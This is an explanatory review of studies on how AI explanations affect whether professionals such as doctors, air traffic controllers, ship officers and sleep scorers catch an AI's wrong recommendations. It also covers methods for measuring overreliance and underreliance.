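| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both kinds of explanation led to better decisions than no explanation. But someone who accepted every verdict would have been right about 14 of the 20 alerts, or 70%. Participants with the chat did about as well, and those with the dashboard did only slightly better.

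The second row is more worrying. When participants had judged an alert correctly and the AI disagreed, those with the chat gave up their own judgement almost nine times out of ten, compared with about seven times out of ten for those with the dashboard. The statistical tests compared all three groups at once, so they don't establish that the chat was worse than the dashboard. But the chat did no better, even though participants rated its explanations as slightly more useful (4.10 against 3.90).

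Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the dashboard encouraged people to inspect the raw data, while the chat presented the same data as a coherent story, which made uncertainty harder to notice. Llama 3.1 had access to the feature scores, so its text was much more closely connected to the model than GPT-4V's, but people evidently still accepted wrong verdicts.

### Explanations in dermatologists' own vocabulary

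More favourable evidence comes from a system that doesn't generate free text. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to recognise the visible characteristics that dermatologists use to tell melanomas from harmless moles, such as an irregular network of pigment. Dermatologists had labelled these characteristics in part of the training data. For each image, the display gave a diagnosis, named the characteristic the model was most confident about and outlined where it appeared. A dermatologist can check this claim by looking at the outlined area.

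The explanation may still not be faithful. The network predicts the diagnosis and the characteristics in separate output layers, so it can correctly name a characteristic that had no influence on the diagnosis. The researchers added the separate layer for the diagnosis so they could also train the network on images without annotations, which made its diagnoses more accurate.

Seventy-six dermatologists diagnosed 16 images each, half of them melanomas. They first worked with the AI's diagnosis alone and then, at least two weeks later, with its diagnosis and explanation. Their average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Thirty-four improved, 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same.

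The improvement was statistically significant but small, at less than half an image per dermatologist. The second round used the same images in the same order, so some of the gain may have come from practice. Chanda and colleagues argue that doctors remember medical images poorly, which is probably true, but the dermatologists could also have become more familiar with the task and the AI.

An earlier version of the system, described in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), increased dermatologists' confidence and trust but did not significantly improve their accuracy. It displayed every characteristic it detected, including those it was unsure about. Chanda and colleagues think this may have confused people, though the newer model was also more accurate and the newer study asked participants to do less. If they are right, showing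 one well-supported reason is better than showing a full list.

The researchers also tracked the dermatologists' eyes. With explanations, their gaze rested on an average of 16.7 points per image when they agreed with the AI and 22.7 when they disagreed. The pattern was similar without explanations. The dermatologists evidently examined an image more closely when the AI contradicted them, which means they looked less closely when they and the AI made the same mistake. For images the AI got wrong, Chanda and colleagues report only that there was no significant difference between the two rounds. The study therefore doesn't show whether the explanations helped dermatologists reject a wrong diagnosis.

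### Marked regions against a typical case

Similar cases did less well than marked regions in a direct comparison. The experiment, run in 2022 and published in *Radiology* in November 2024, had 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, read eight chest X-rays each. Every X-ray came with advice, supposedly from an AI, that was correct in six cases and wrong in two.

One group saw boxes drawn around the areas that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. The other saw a typical X-ray of the predicted disease next to the patient's, with a note that the AI had found them similar. Three radiologists, rather than a model, prepared both kinds of explanation to look like the work of a good AI system. The experiment therefore compares two ways of presenting advice and doesn't test whether a real model's explanations would be accurate.

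When the advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with a typical case. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But each physician saw only two cases with wrong advice, so the experiment could have missed a real difference.

With boxes, physicians also spent less time considering the advice and accepted it sooner, whether or not it was correct. The researchers interpret this as reliance without checking. Faster decisions help when the advice is good, but physicians who accept boxes this readily may also miss the AI's mistakes. The type of explanation had no clear effect on how useful physicians found the advice, so asking them which type was more useful would not have revealed the difference.

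The results for wrong advice are another reason to doubt that expertise is enough protection. When the advice was wrong, about three-quarters of the diagnoses were wrong too, even though more than half of the participants were radiologists. The experiment didn't measure how they would have done without advice, so they might have made some of those mistakes anyway. Paul Yi, one of its senior authors, warned in the society's press release that relying too much on the computer is a problem "because AI is not always right".

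Showing a radiologist a single typical X-ray of the predicted disease is also a poor use of past cases, because the radiologist already knows what the disease looks like and learns nothing about other diseases that look similar. A grid operator considering a switching action would learn more from the five most similar days on record, chosen without regard to the AI's proposal. If the same action had failed to clear the overload on two of those days, the operator would have good reason to run another simulation before taking it.

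## Deciding how much to show and when

A grid operator planning for tomorrow has time to look through five similar days, but a controller with three minutes to resolve a conflict does not. So after choosing a form of explanation, the designer has to decide how much detail to give, when to show the explanation, and whether to show it automatically or only on request. If the explanation compares the recommendation with an alternative, someone also has to choose the alternative.

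Extra detail in an explanation takes operators time to read and can change how they respond to a recommendation in ways the developers didn't expect, so giving more of it isn't always safer.

### More detail did not mean more agreement

MAHALO, a European research project that had finished its trials by 2023, tested different amounts of detail on air traffic controllers. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues describe simulations with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. The analysis covered 32 of them because the data from the other two were faulty.

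The researchers also wanted to know whether controllers respond better to an AI that solves conflicts the way they would themselves. Each controller therefore began by solving 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, the same controllers received recommendations of three kinds:

- Personal recommendations followed the controller's own habits. The researchers had too little data to train a separate model for each person, so they looked for consistent patterns in how each controller had solved repeated conflicts.
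- Group recommendations came from a neural network trained on the solutions of many controllers.
- Optimised recommendations came from a model that learned by trial and error to keep aircraft apart with as little detour as possible. It ignored the controllers' habits.

Every recommendation was a new heading for one aircraft. The simplest display showed only a line in the new direction. A more detailed one added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would cause a conflict. The most detailed one also added a short text giving the AI's target distance between the two aircraft at their closest point. Each controller saw all nine combinations of recommendation and display in two traffic scenarios. They could accept or change each recommendation.

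The amount of detail had no significant overall effect on any of the seven measures, which included acceptance, agreement, workload and response time. If anything, controllers responded slightly less favourably to more detail. In one Italian scenario, they agreed less with the personal and optimised recommendations when given more detail, and more with the group ones.

The kind of recommendation mattered more, but not consistently. In one Italian scenario, controllers agreed more with the optimised recommendations than with those based on their own habits. In one Swedish scenario it was the other way round.

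Westin and colleagues think the separation distance explains much of this. Controllers add a margin to the five-mile minimum, and some prefer a larger margin than others. The optimised model's target was about seven miles in Italy and more than ten in Sweden. For each scenario, the researchers split the controllers in half by how close their usual distance was to the model's. In one Italian scenario with the most detailed display, the half with similar preferences typically left the distance unchanged. The other half typically changed it by about 2.6 miles and accepted fewer recommendations without changes.

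Seven measures, three displays and four scenarios gave 84 possible comparisons between the halves, about four of which would be significant by chance. The researchers found 11 significant differences, and ten of them fitted this account, so the pattern is probably real, though any single result could be due to chance.

### When lower acceptance is a good sign

Suppose a controller likes to keep aircraft ten miles apart, and the AI proposes a turn that would leave only seven. If the display shows just a line, the turn looks fine and the controller accepts it, but if it also shows the distance, the controller turns the aircraft a few degrees further. Acceptance falls in this case because the explanation includes information that matters to the controller.

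Something like this may have happened in the other Italian scenario. With the simplest display, controllers whose preferences were far from the model's agreed with it more than the others did. With the most detailed display they agreed less, although that difference could be due to chance. Westin and colleagues conclude that an explanation should help controllers decide whether a recommendation suits the situation, and that understanding more won't always make them more likely to accept it.

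But a fall in acceptance doesn't prove that an explanation worked, because a confusing explanation would lower acceptance too. Seven miles is also a safe distance, and a controller who insists on ten may make aircraft fly further for no good reason. Researchers could distinguish useful rejections from needless ones only by including some deliberately wrong recommendations in a test, and Westin and colleagues don't describe doing so. Their results suggest that detail helps controllers notice when a recommendation differs from their own preferences, which is easier than noticing a mistake.

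Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, turned the project's results into guidelines. They recommend explaining more when the controller and the AI disagree, showing only the intended separation when time is short, and letting controllers choose what to see and when. They also conclude that controllers don't need transparency "as long as the system is doing the right thing". That conclusion is much less helpful, because controllers have to find out whether the system is doing the right thing, and seeing the intended separation helps them do so.

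### Explanations for training, consequences for the job

TAPAS, another European project from the early 2020s, studied two jobs with different deadlines. In *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, Valle, Lema and colleagues describe an AI system for planners, who look a day ahead for areas where too many flights will arrive at once. A second system helped controllers resolve conflicts up to ten minutes ahead. Both systems learned by trial and error in simulated traffic, and staff from ENAIRE, the Spanish air traffic company, tried each one in a three-day simulation.

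The planners could see how the AI had built its solution step by step, and why it had delayed a particular flight. They said they wouldn't consult this much detail at work, although it would probably be useful in training and when certifying the system. Even with hours to spare, they were more interested in what the solution would do to each sector, including the total delay and the number of flights affected, and they wanted to be able to trace these totals back to individual flights.

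The controllers saw a table that described the conflict and ranked the possible instructions, but they received no account of how the AI had reached its decision. They said they needed only some of the table, mainly which aircraft were involved, how soon the conflict would occur, how close the aircraft would come, the best solution, and when the aircraft could return to its planned route. They preferred to see one solution by default, with others on request. The researchers first put the table on a second screen but later moved it onto the radar screen, which the controllers found very useful because they don't like to look away from the traffic.

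Valle and colleagues report that people welcomed explanations during training but rarely returned to them once they understood the AI's approach. They conclude that trust comes mostly from seeing the system work well. The planners already trusted an older program that assigns delays without explaining them. *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026), on a four-year project at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), reports that trust depends on both performance and openness about what the AI can and can't do. The two findings are compatible if operators learn the AI's limits in training and see the results of its advice on the job.

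The evidence from TAPAS consists of opinions and observations. Valle and colleagues don't say how many people took part, and they didn't compare the same system with and without explanations. The controllers also tended to accept solutions they disagreed with, as long as the solutions resolved the conflict. The researchers did make the AI malfunction in some runs where it acted by itself, and the controllers always noticed and took over. Valle and colleagues had expected this because the controllers were so well trained.

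### Detail in layers

Designers don't have to choose one amount of detail for every situation. Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues (2025), in *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces*, describe an assistant for the control tower at Alicante airport in Spain. It suggests the order in which aircraft should land and take off, and its designers set a reading time for each layer of information:

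| Layer | Reading time |
|---|---|
| Overview of expected traffic | Under 5 seconds |
| Suggested change and the main reason for it | Under 10 seconds |
| Data behind the change | Under 1 minute |
| Record of all changes, for review after the shift | 1 to 5 minutes |

A controller can point at an aircraft's number for a short explanation or click on it for a longer one. The designers expect controllers to use the short one most. It shows when the aircraft should use the runway and, if the order has changed, which aircraft now goes first.

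Venditti and colleagues adapted the layers from a framework for military command systems and removed some that controllers found unnecessary. The reading times are design targets, supported by early sessions with simple prototypes. Nobody has shown that a busy controller takes in the second layer in ten seconds.

### How much do pilots need to know about the AI?

Researchers in the European project JARVIS studied this question with commercial pilots. According to DLR (2025), 21 pilots flew three scenarios in its simulator in September and October 2025, once with a digital assistant and once without. The assistant followed air traffic control instructions during taxiing and take-off, helped with decisions in cruise, and supported preparations for landing. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes, recorded their decisions, measured their workload and awareness of the situation, and asked how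 much they trusted the system.

Neither DLR's announcement nor CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* gives any results. The project's list of results on CORDIS includes validation reports and a white paper on human-AI teaming, which are the obvious places to look for an answer.

Comparing flights with and without the assistant can show whether it helps, but not how much pilots need to know about the AI. To learn that, researchers would have to give pilots different amounts of information about the same assistant, as Ternus did in a 2024 thesis with 18 pilots in an Airbus A320 simulator. In a later comparison of two versions of that system, extra information helped pilots judge their own trust without necessarily raising it. That comparison is still a better guide to how much pilots need to know than anything in the JARVIS announcements.

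### Why this manoeuvre and not that one

A contrastive explanation, which compares an action with an alternative, can be short because it leaves out everything the two actions have in common. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) built such explanations for a system that helps ships avoid collisions. The supervising officer either approves the system's proposed manoeuvre or takes control.

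The system simulates many possible manoeuvres and gives each one a penalty score that adds up factors such as collision risk, breaches of the rules at sea and departure from the planned course. It proposes the manoeuvre with the lowest score. To explain the choice, the software looks for the factor on which the proposal has the biggest advantage over the alternative.

Suppose two ships are approaching each other head-on, and the costs are as follows:

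| Cost | Turn right (proposed) | Keep course | Turn left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 10 | 60 | 12 |
| Breaking the rules | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Leaving the planned course | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 25 | 60 | 57 |

The biggest advantage of turning right over keeping course is a reduction of 50 in collision risk, so the explanation gives the distance at which the ships would pass. The biggest advantage of turning right over turning left is 30 points for following the rules, so the explanation names the rule. An officer who was thinking of turning left would learn little from the first explanation.

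These explanations are faithful in what they include, since they use the numbers that decided the choice, and the officer can check a passing distance or a rule. But the method depends on a system whose costs have names that an officer would recognise, and a neural network that outputs a manoeuvre directly has no such costs. The method also leaves out whatever the alternative does better. In the example, the officer wouldn't learn that keeping course avoids a detour. Miller criticised conventional explanations for the same one-sidedness.

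Jose and colleagues tried the display on four experienced deck officers. Each officer watched videos of four encounters, which they could pause and rewind, and accepted or declined the proposed manoeuvre. The software predicted the encounter, so the explanation appeared before the ship had to turn. The explanation compared the proposed manoeuvre with the original route and one alternative the researchers had picked.

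The officers generally found the comparisons useful for understanding the system, but their ratings suggested that the explanations added to their workload and could slow their reactions. One officer paid little attention to them in a simple encounter because the ship's path on the map was clear enough. Another thought the explanations could speed up decisions when several ships were involved. The officers disagreed about when explanations should appear, and Jose and colleagues suggest providing them on request.

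Three of the four officers wanted to choose the alternative themselves. This makes sense because the researchers' guesses were not always good. One officer pointed out that ships rarely slow down to avoid a collision, so there was little point in comparing the proposal with a slower speed. One officer suggested a reasonable compromise, in which the system offers an alternative and the officer can replace it.

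Three officers also declined the manoeuvre in an encounter with two oncoming ships. They wanted to contact the other ships and agree on one that the rules don't normally allow. The system couldn't contact them, so a comparison of its own options couldn't have included this plan.

The study can't show whether contrastive explanations improve decisions, because it had four participants, no version without explanations and no deliberately wrong proposals. The officers' sense that their workload increased is also subjective, since nobody measured their reaction times.

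### Help from the start or as a later review

An AI can give its answer while the operator is working or after they have finished. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) compared the two timings in a study of eight professionals who analyse overnight sleep recordings. They marked arousals, brief disturbances of sleep that show up in brain activity, and a neural network suggested where these occurred.

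In some sessions, the scorers saw the AI's suggestions from the start. In others, they marked the recording by hand and then used the suggestions to review their work. They used each approach with and without explanations, which included the AI's confidence and the signals it had relied on.

| AI's role | Median time without explanations | Median time with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Help from the start | 18 minutes | 36 minutes |
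| Later review | 38 minutes | 66 minutes |

Explanations and reviewing each roughly doubled the time scorers took, although the experiment required them to study the explanations and they would probably get faster with practice. Six of the eight scorers preferred to have help from the start.

Reviewing produced more accurate totals, which doctors use for diagnosis. Scorers tended to find too few arousals, but the undercount was about 24 percentage points smaller with reviewing than with help from the start. One scorer who had help from the start checked only the moments the AI had flagged and finished in five minutes. This worked well because the AI happened to do well on that recording, but the scorer would have missed anything the AI missed.

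Kraft and colleagues also report that explanations improved performance by about 30% when scorers used the AI for review. This figure is easy to misread. It compares the scorers' results with the AI's own results on the same recording, using a score on which 1 is perfect:

| Review session | Scorers with AI | AI alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With explanations | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Without explanations | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.69 |

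The ratio is 30% higher with explanations, but the scorers' own result is only about 13% higher. The rest of the difference is due to the AI doing worse on the recording that came with explanations. Each kind of session used a different patient's recording, so even the 13% could partly reflect an easier patient. The same problem affects the comparison of totals.

More importantly, these results count an answer as right if it matches the clinical records that Kraft and colleagues used to train the AI. Experts often disagree about arousals, so the researchers also built a consensus from the clinical record and the scorers' own unaided marks. Measured against that consensus, the average score was 0.57 both before and after reviewing with the AI. Scorers found more of the consensus arousals (84%, up from 69%), but a smaller share of their marks were correct (44%, down from 51%). They accepted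 many of the AI's false alarms along with its good suggestions, and they added more of its suggestions when it explained them.

### Asking operators to decide first

Reviewing is one way to make people think for themselves before they see the AI's answer. Researchers call such techniques cognitive forcing. Kraft and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which users often followed the AI's suggestions even when they were wrong, unless the interface made them stop and think.

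In the sleep study, reviewing took about twice as long when scorers decided first, and most would rather not have done so. They also still accepted false alarms, and deciding first doesn't help much if people then add whatever the AI suggests. Physicians diagnosing skin conditions deferred to the AI more often when it answered first, but the difference was too uncertain to conclude that the order mattered.

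In air traffic control, by contrast, Cocchioni and colleagues draw on MAHALO to recommend that a system give its advice before the controller has decided what to do. Later advice may conflict with the controller's plan, and the controller may not have time to resolve the disagreement.

Whether operators should form their own answer before seeing the AI's therefore depends partly on how much time they have. A clinician who can wait for a blood test can write down a diagnosis first, but a controller at peak traffic doesn't have time to solve every conflict before seeing the AI's solution. When there is a little time, a designer could ask for something quicker than a full answer, such as having the controller click on the aircraft they would turn. Operators can also do some of the thinking before there is a problem, as pilots did when they had continuous hints during normal flight.

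### A rule of thumb for seconds, minutes and hours

As a starting point, reading the explanation should take no more than about a tenth of the time available for the decision. A controller with three minutes would have 18 seconds to read, which is enough for the first two layers at Alicante but not the third. The tenth is a judgement, and designers should adjust it after watching operators use the display.

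| Time to decide | What to show | Evidence | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | The recommendation, what it applies to, and one number the operator can check | MAHALO controllers seemed to use the separation distance when they could see it | One well-chosen number is enough to catch the most serious mistakes |
| Minutes | The same, plus the main consequence; a contrast with an alternative on request | TAPAS controllers wanted one solution by default and others on request; three of four ship's officers wanted to choose the alternative | The benefit of a contrast outweighs the added workload in complicated situations |
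| Hours | The consequences of several options, with the details behind them; the operator's own view first | TAPAS planners wanted consequences they could trace to individual flights; sleep scorers who worked by hand first had more accurate totals by one standard | Better decisions justify the extra time when mistakes are costly |

Most of this evidence concerns what operators wanted or how they responded to sound advice, so it doesn't establish that these displays would help them reject bad advice.

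We also think that, whatever the deadline, the system should automatically show a note of anything important the AI has not considered, such as the traffic at Hanover.

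## Testing whether operators catch the AI's mistakes

Researchers have to give operators some bad advice to find out whether an explanation helps them reject it. Many studies don't do this, including the evaluation of GridOptions.

### The minimum test

In the smallest useful test, operators make decisions without the AI, with its recommendation, and with its recommendation plus an explanation. Each condition includes some cases that the AI gets right and some that it gets wrong.

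| What the operator sees | Cases the AI gets right | Cases the AI gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | How often operators succeed alone | How often they make the AI's mistake anyway |
| Recommendation | Underreliance | Overreliance |
| Recommendation and explanation | Underreliance | Overreliance |

The two rates are:

- Overreliance = wrong recommendations that operators follow ÷ all wrong recommendations they see
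- Underreliance = right recommendations that operators reject ÷ all right recommendations they see

In the earlier example of 100 recommendations, operators without explanations rejected 18 of the 90 correct ones, an underreliance rate of 20%, and followed 4 of the 10 wrong ones, an overreliance rate of 40%. Dividing the 4 by all 100 recommendations would understate overreliance at 4%, mostly because the AI was rarely wrong.

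The test needs a group of operators working without the AI, because some operators would make the same mistake as the AI on their own. For example, one of the eight pilots without AI overlooked the traffic at Hanover. Guessing can also look like overreliance. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, had people find the way out of mazes with four possible exits. Someone who guesses will pick the AI's wrong exit 25% of the time, compared with 50% on a yes-or-no question.

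Researchers should also record whether the final decision was right, since an operator can reject bad advice and then make a different mistake. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes two hypothetical people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories. Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations always let them tell when to accept its answer, so neither ever overrelies or underrelies on it. Yet Avery's accuracy with the AI is 82%, up from 80% alone, while Blake's is 55%, up from 50%.

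Several decisions may be acceptable on a power grid, so *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (2022) scores each decision by its consequences. One penalty reflects how much the operator changed, such as the number of generators switched on or off. Another adds up how far each component remains outside its limits.

A recommendation should count as wrong only if it was wrong on the information available at the time. Fok and Weld describe two identical loan applications, where one borrower repays and the other defaults. It makes little sense to call relying on the same advice appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other. For an air traffic controller, a fair planted error would be a recommendation to turn a plane towards another aircraft visible on the radar.

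### Why ratings are not enough

People's ratings of AI explanations are much easier to collect than data on their decisions. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) notes that most evaluations focus on understanding, trust and performance. Of these, only performance measures can show whether people make better decisions.

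*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026) reports a survey of seafarers that used still images of two encounters between ships. Participants assessed each situation themselves, then saw a simulated assistant's decision with importance scores for speed and rudder. The assistant was always right. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 completed it, and about half of those were captains or officers of the watch.

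Their trust was moderate and hardly differed between the simple encounter and the crowded one. Most said the assistant had not changed what they intended to do. In their comments, several worried about overreliance, and one feared that the officer "would stop thinking by himself". The survey couldn't show whether this would happen, because the assistant never gave bad advice. The eight statements about explanations also turned out to measure three different things, so averaging them into one score for explanation quality would not be very meaningful.

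High trust is desirable only if the AI deserves it. An operator can also understand an explanation perfectly without seeing what it leaves out. The pilots who chose Hanover, for example, understood the highlights well enough. Satisfaction can even be lower when performance is better. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite an experiment on cognitive forcing in which people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

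Counting how often people agree with the AI isn't enough either. Campagner (2026) found agreement of up to 81% in four medical case studies, but the AI's effect on the quality of decisions varied considerably. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes an experiment with people who screened entries to a competition for social projects. The AI's recommendations improved their decisions. Adding written reasons made them follow the AI more often but didn't improve their decisions further.

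### Weighing the gains against the losses

If an explanation reduces underreliance but increases overreliance, whether it is worth having depends on how often the AI is right. The results for lay people in the dermatology experiment by Xu and colleagues show how to work this out. The figures are changes in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with working alone:

| Display | AI right | AI wrong |
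|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Prediction with written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 |
| Effect of adding reasons | +4.8 | −6.5 |

Adding reasons raises accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI is right and lowers it by 6.5 points when the AI is wrong. If the AI is right in a proportion p of cases, the overall change is 4.8p − 6.5(1 − p) points. This is zero when p is 57.5%, and below that the reasons lower overall accuracy. In the experiment the AI was right 83.3% of the time, so the reasons added about 2.9 points.

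This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious. At 83.3% accuracy, the gain is 4.8 × 0.833 = 4.0 points and the loss is 6.5 × 0.167 = 1.08 points. The reasons do more harm than good if the harm from an error caused by bad advice is more than about 3.7 times (4.0 / 1.08) the benefit of a correct answer. If the harm is ten times the benefit, the AI has to be right more than 93% of the time for the reasons to be worthwhile. Differences this large are realistic, since an unnecessary appointment does far less harm than a missed melanoma.

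These figures come from lay people and only illustrate the method, so the 57.5% does not apply to a control room. It is imprecise even for lay people, because going from right to wrong advice lowered accuracy significantly more with written reasons than with the bare prediction, but the size of that difference is uncertain. The formula also assumes that people respond to explanations the same way however often the AI is wrong, but they would probably follow a less accurate AI less readily.

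### Safe and unsafe advice in intensive care

Researchers at Imperial College London studied how AI advice affects the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors often give these patients intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Far too much or too little of either can be fatal, but there is no agreed best dose.

In the first experiment, reported in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive-care doctors each received 16 written cases. Some cases came with no advice. Others included what colleagues had prescribed, an AI's recommendation, or the AI's recommendation with a list of the inputs that had influenced it most. The AI was trained on the records of about 17,000 patients.

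Doctors' fluid doses differed from those prescribed without advice by an average of 90 millilitres an hour when they saw only the AI's recommendation and 85 when they also saw its explanation. The explanation had no clear effect on vasopressor doses either. Doctors took about 80 seconds per case with or without it, so they may have barely read it. Their ratings of its usefulness didn't predict how closely they followed the AI. Because there was no agreed right dose, the experiment could measure how much the AI influenced doctors, but not whether they relied on it too much.

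The second experiment did include dangerous advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 doctors each treated six patients in a simulation suite with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. The doctors examined the patient and prescribed doses, then saw the AI's recommendation and could revise their prescription. They also said whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

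The researchers invented the recommendations. Four were safe, and two involved extreme doses, such as a large increase in vasopressors for a patient with leaky heart valves and high blood pressure. Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. If letting the doses go ahead counts as following the AI, overreliance was 17% and underreliance was 29%.

According to the paper's summary, doctors rejected 92% of the unsafe recommendations, but that includes cases where they asked for a senior opinion without stopping the doses. About 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations would have gone ahead, or about six if a senior colleague had stopped all the ones referred to them. The nurse also followed a script to argue for one unsafe recommendation per doctor, and persuaded two junior doctors to let it through.

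### Did the explanations help?

Each recommendation came with four explanations on the same screen: how much better the AI rated its dose than the alternatives, the predicted effect on the risk of death, the most important inputs, and the past cases that had influenced the AI most. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports where 19 of the doctors looked. Their gaze rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times with unsafe advice and 704 times with safe advice. It rested on the explanations an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The doctors also did not look back at the chart or monitor significantly more after unsafe advice.

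There is therefore no evidence that attention to the explanations helped doctors reject unsafe advice, but the experiment could hardly have found any. Each patient's safe and unsafe recommendations came with the same explanations, so nothing in them could have revealed the danger. No group worked without explanations, and 19 doctors were too few to detect a modest difference. The doctors had also just chosen their own doses, so an extreme recommendation would have stood out even without explanations.

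The eye tracking gave another reason to be careful with ratings. Doctors rated the past cases as the least useful explanation, yet looked at them the most relative to their size on the screen. They may have looked at them more simply because the past cases contained more text.

Nagendran and colleagues suggest that a better experiment would have six conditions: safe and unsafe advice, each with a good explanation, a poor one or none. Poor explanations are worth including because people may respond to the mere presence of an explanation. When Shafti, Derks and colleagues (2022) tested people who were not clinicians, explanations made the AI's advice more influential, but it didn't seem to matter whether they were good or poor.

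### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that overreliance is often a choice. People weigh the effort of checking the AI against the risk of following it, and an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier.

Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and each mistake is as bad for the operator as losing 20 minutes' work. Following the AI blindly then loses two minutes on average. Solving the problem from scratch takes five minutes and checking the AI's answer takes four, so blind following is the best option. If an explanation cuts the check to 30 seconds, checking takes only one minute on average, including the time to solve the cases the AI got wrong. But if the AI improves to 99%, blind following loses just 12 seconds on average, and even the 30-second check no longer seems worthwhile. A mistake in a control room can be far worse than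 losing 20 minutes' work, but an operator who has never seen the AI fail may not take that into account.

The maze experiments, with 731 online participants in total, support the theory. The AI was right about 80% of the mazes, and when it was wrong, its suggested path went through a wall. Highlighting the path reduced overreliance in large mazes but not clearly in small or medium ones, which people could solve more easily by themselves. Writing out the path as "left, up, right" didn't help, because it was laborious to follow. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody followed the AI's wrong answers, although only 15 people saw this version. People also overrelied less when they earned 50 cents for a right answer instead of one cent.

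Fok and Weld make the stronger claim that explanations improve a decision only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. They consider an explanation's faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision. They classified 29 earlier tests. In five, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five people and AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people and AI together also did better than either alone when people saw just the AI's answer and its confidence, without an explanation.

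This pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. The five successes also involved mazes, trivia and questions about texts, where answers are unusually easy to verify, so the tasks may account for the results as much as the explanations do.

Results from professionals fit the theory reasonably well. Marking a suspicious artery on a brain scan seemed to help doctors, who no longer had to search for it. The chat about drone alerts was easy to read but gave people no quick way to check the AI's verdict, and they abandoned most of their correct judgements when the AI disagreed.

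In the diversion experiment, pilots could check the highlights for Hanover in seconds, but that check couldn't tell them whether Hanover was the best choice. Fok and Weld describe a similar case, in which an AI says which of three exits from a maze is nearest. Drawing the path to that exit proves only that someone can reach it. To verify that it is the nearest, a person needs the shortest path to each exit.

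A failed check can mislead too. If the AI's path crosses a wall, there may still be another way to the same exit. Likewise, a diagnosis may still be correct even if a clinician finds that the stated reason for it is false.

A more serious objection is that operators often can't verify an answer in time. Confirming a diagnosis may take hours, and nobody can be certain of tomorrow's wind. Fok and Weld accept that explanations can help less in such cases, though even a partial check may be worthwhile if it takes little effort. Their theory also covers only one decision at a time, whereas an operator may use the same AI for years. They acknowledge that faithful explanations could help people learn what an AI can and can't do, making it easier to decide when to check its advice.

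### How these tests go wrong

Experts are hard to recruit. Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance for Power Grid*, tested a neural network that recommends how to keep a grid within its limits if a component fails. They used a realistic simulated control room, a trust questionnaire and a heart-rate monitor to estimate workload, but had only one participant, a research engineer with control-room experience. He worked through six scenarios with and without the tool.

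The operator often disregarded the tool's recommendations and was slightly faster without it, though the difference could be due to chance. The interviews were more informative and produced two findings useful to a developer. The tool identified equipment by number, while operators use substation names, and its advice departed from normal practice. But Wenskovitch and colleagues don't report how many of the rejected recommendations were right, so we can't tell whether the operator relied on the tool too little or was right to be sceptical.

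Even several experts may be too few to give a meaningful average. In *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* (2025), two radiologists each accepted 8.3% of the AI's false alarms on chest X-rays and a third accepted 66.7%, so the average of 28% isn't close to any individual's rate. Even if operators reject all 30 wrong recommendations in a test, the true rate of overreliance could still be about 10%, and higher if only a few people made the 30 decisions. Researchers can learn more from a small group by having everyone work under every condition, with different cases in each, as in the first sepsis experiment.

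Recruiting beginners instead would give a larger sample but could change the result. In *Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice* (2025), a study of AI for eye disease, trainees changed 75.4% of their decisions that disagreed with the AI's first choice, while experts changed 42.6%. A test should include both groups if both will use the tool.

Planted errors are often too obvious. The unsafe doses in the sepsis experiment were deliberately extreme, so doctors would probably miss borderline errors more often. It is better to use mistakes the model has made, as Xu and colleagues did, because invented mistakes may not resemble real ones. Experts who aren't taking part should then judge how hard each mistake is to spot. The sepsis researchers tried out their cases on colleagues beforehand, and 93% of the colleagues' judgements about which advice was safe matched their own.

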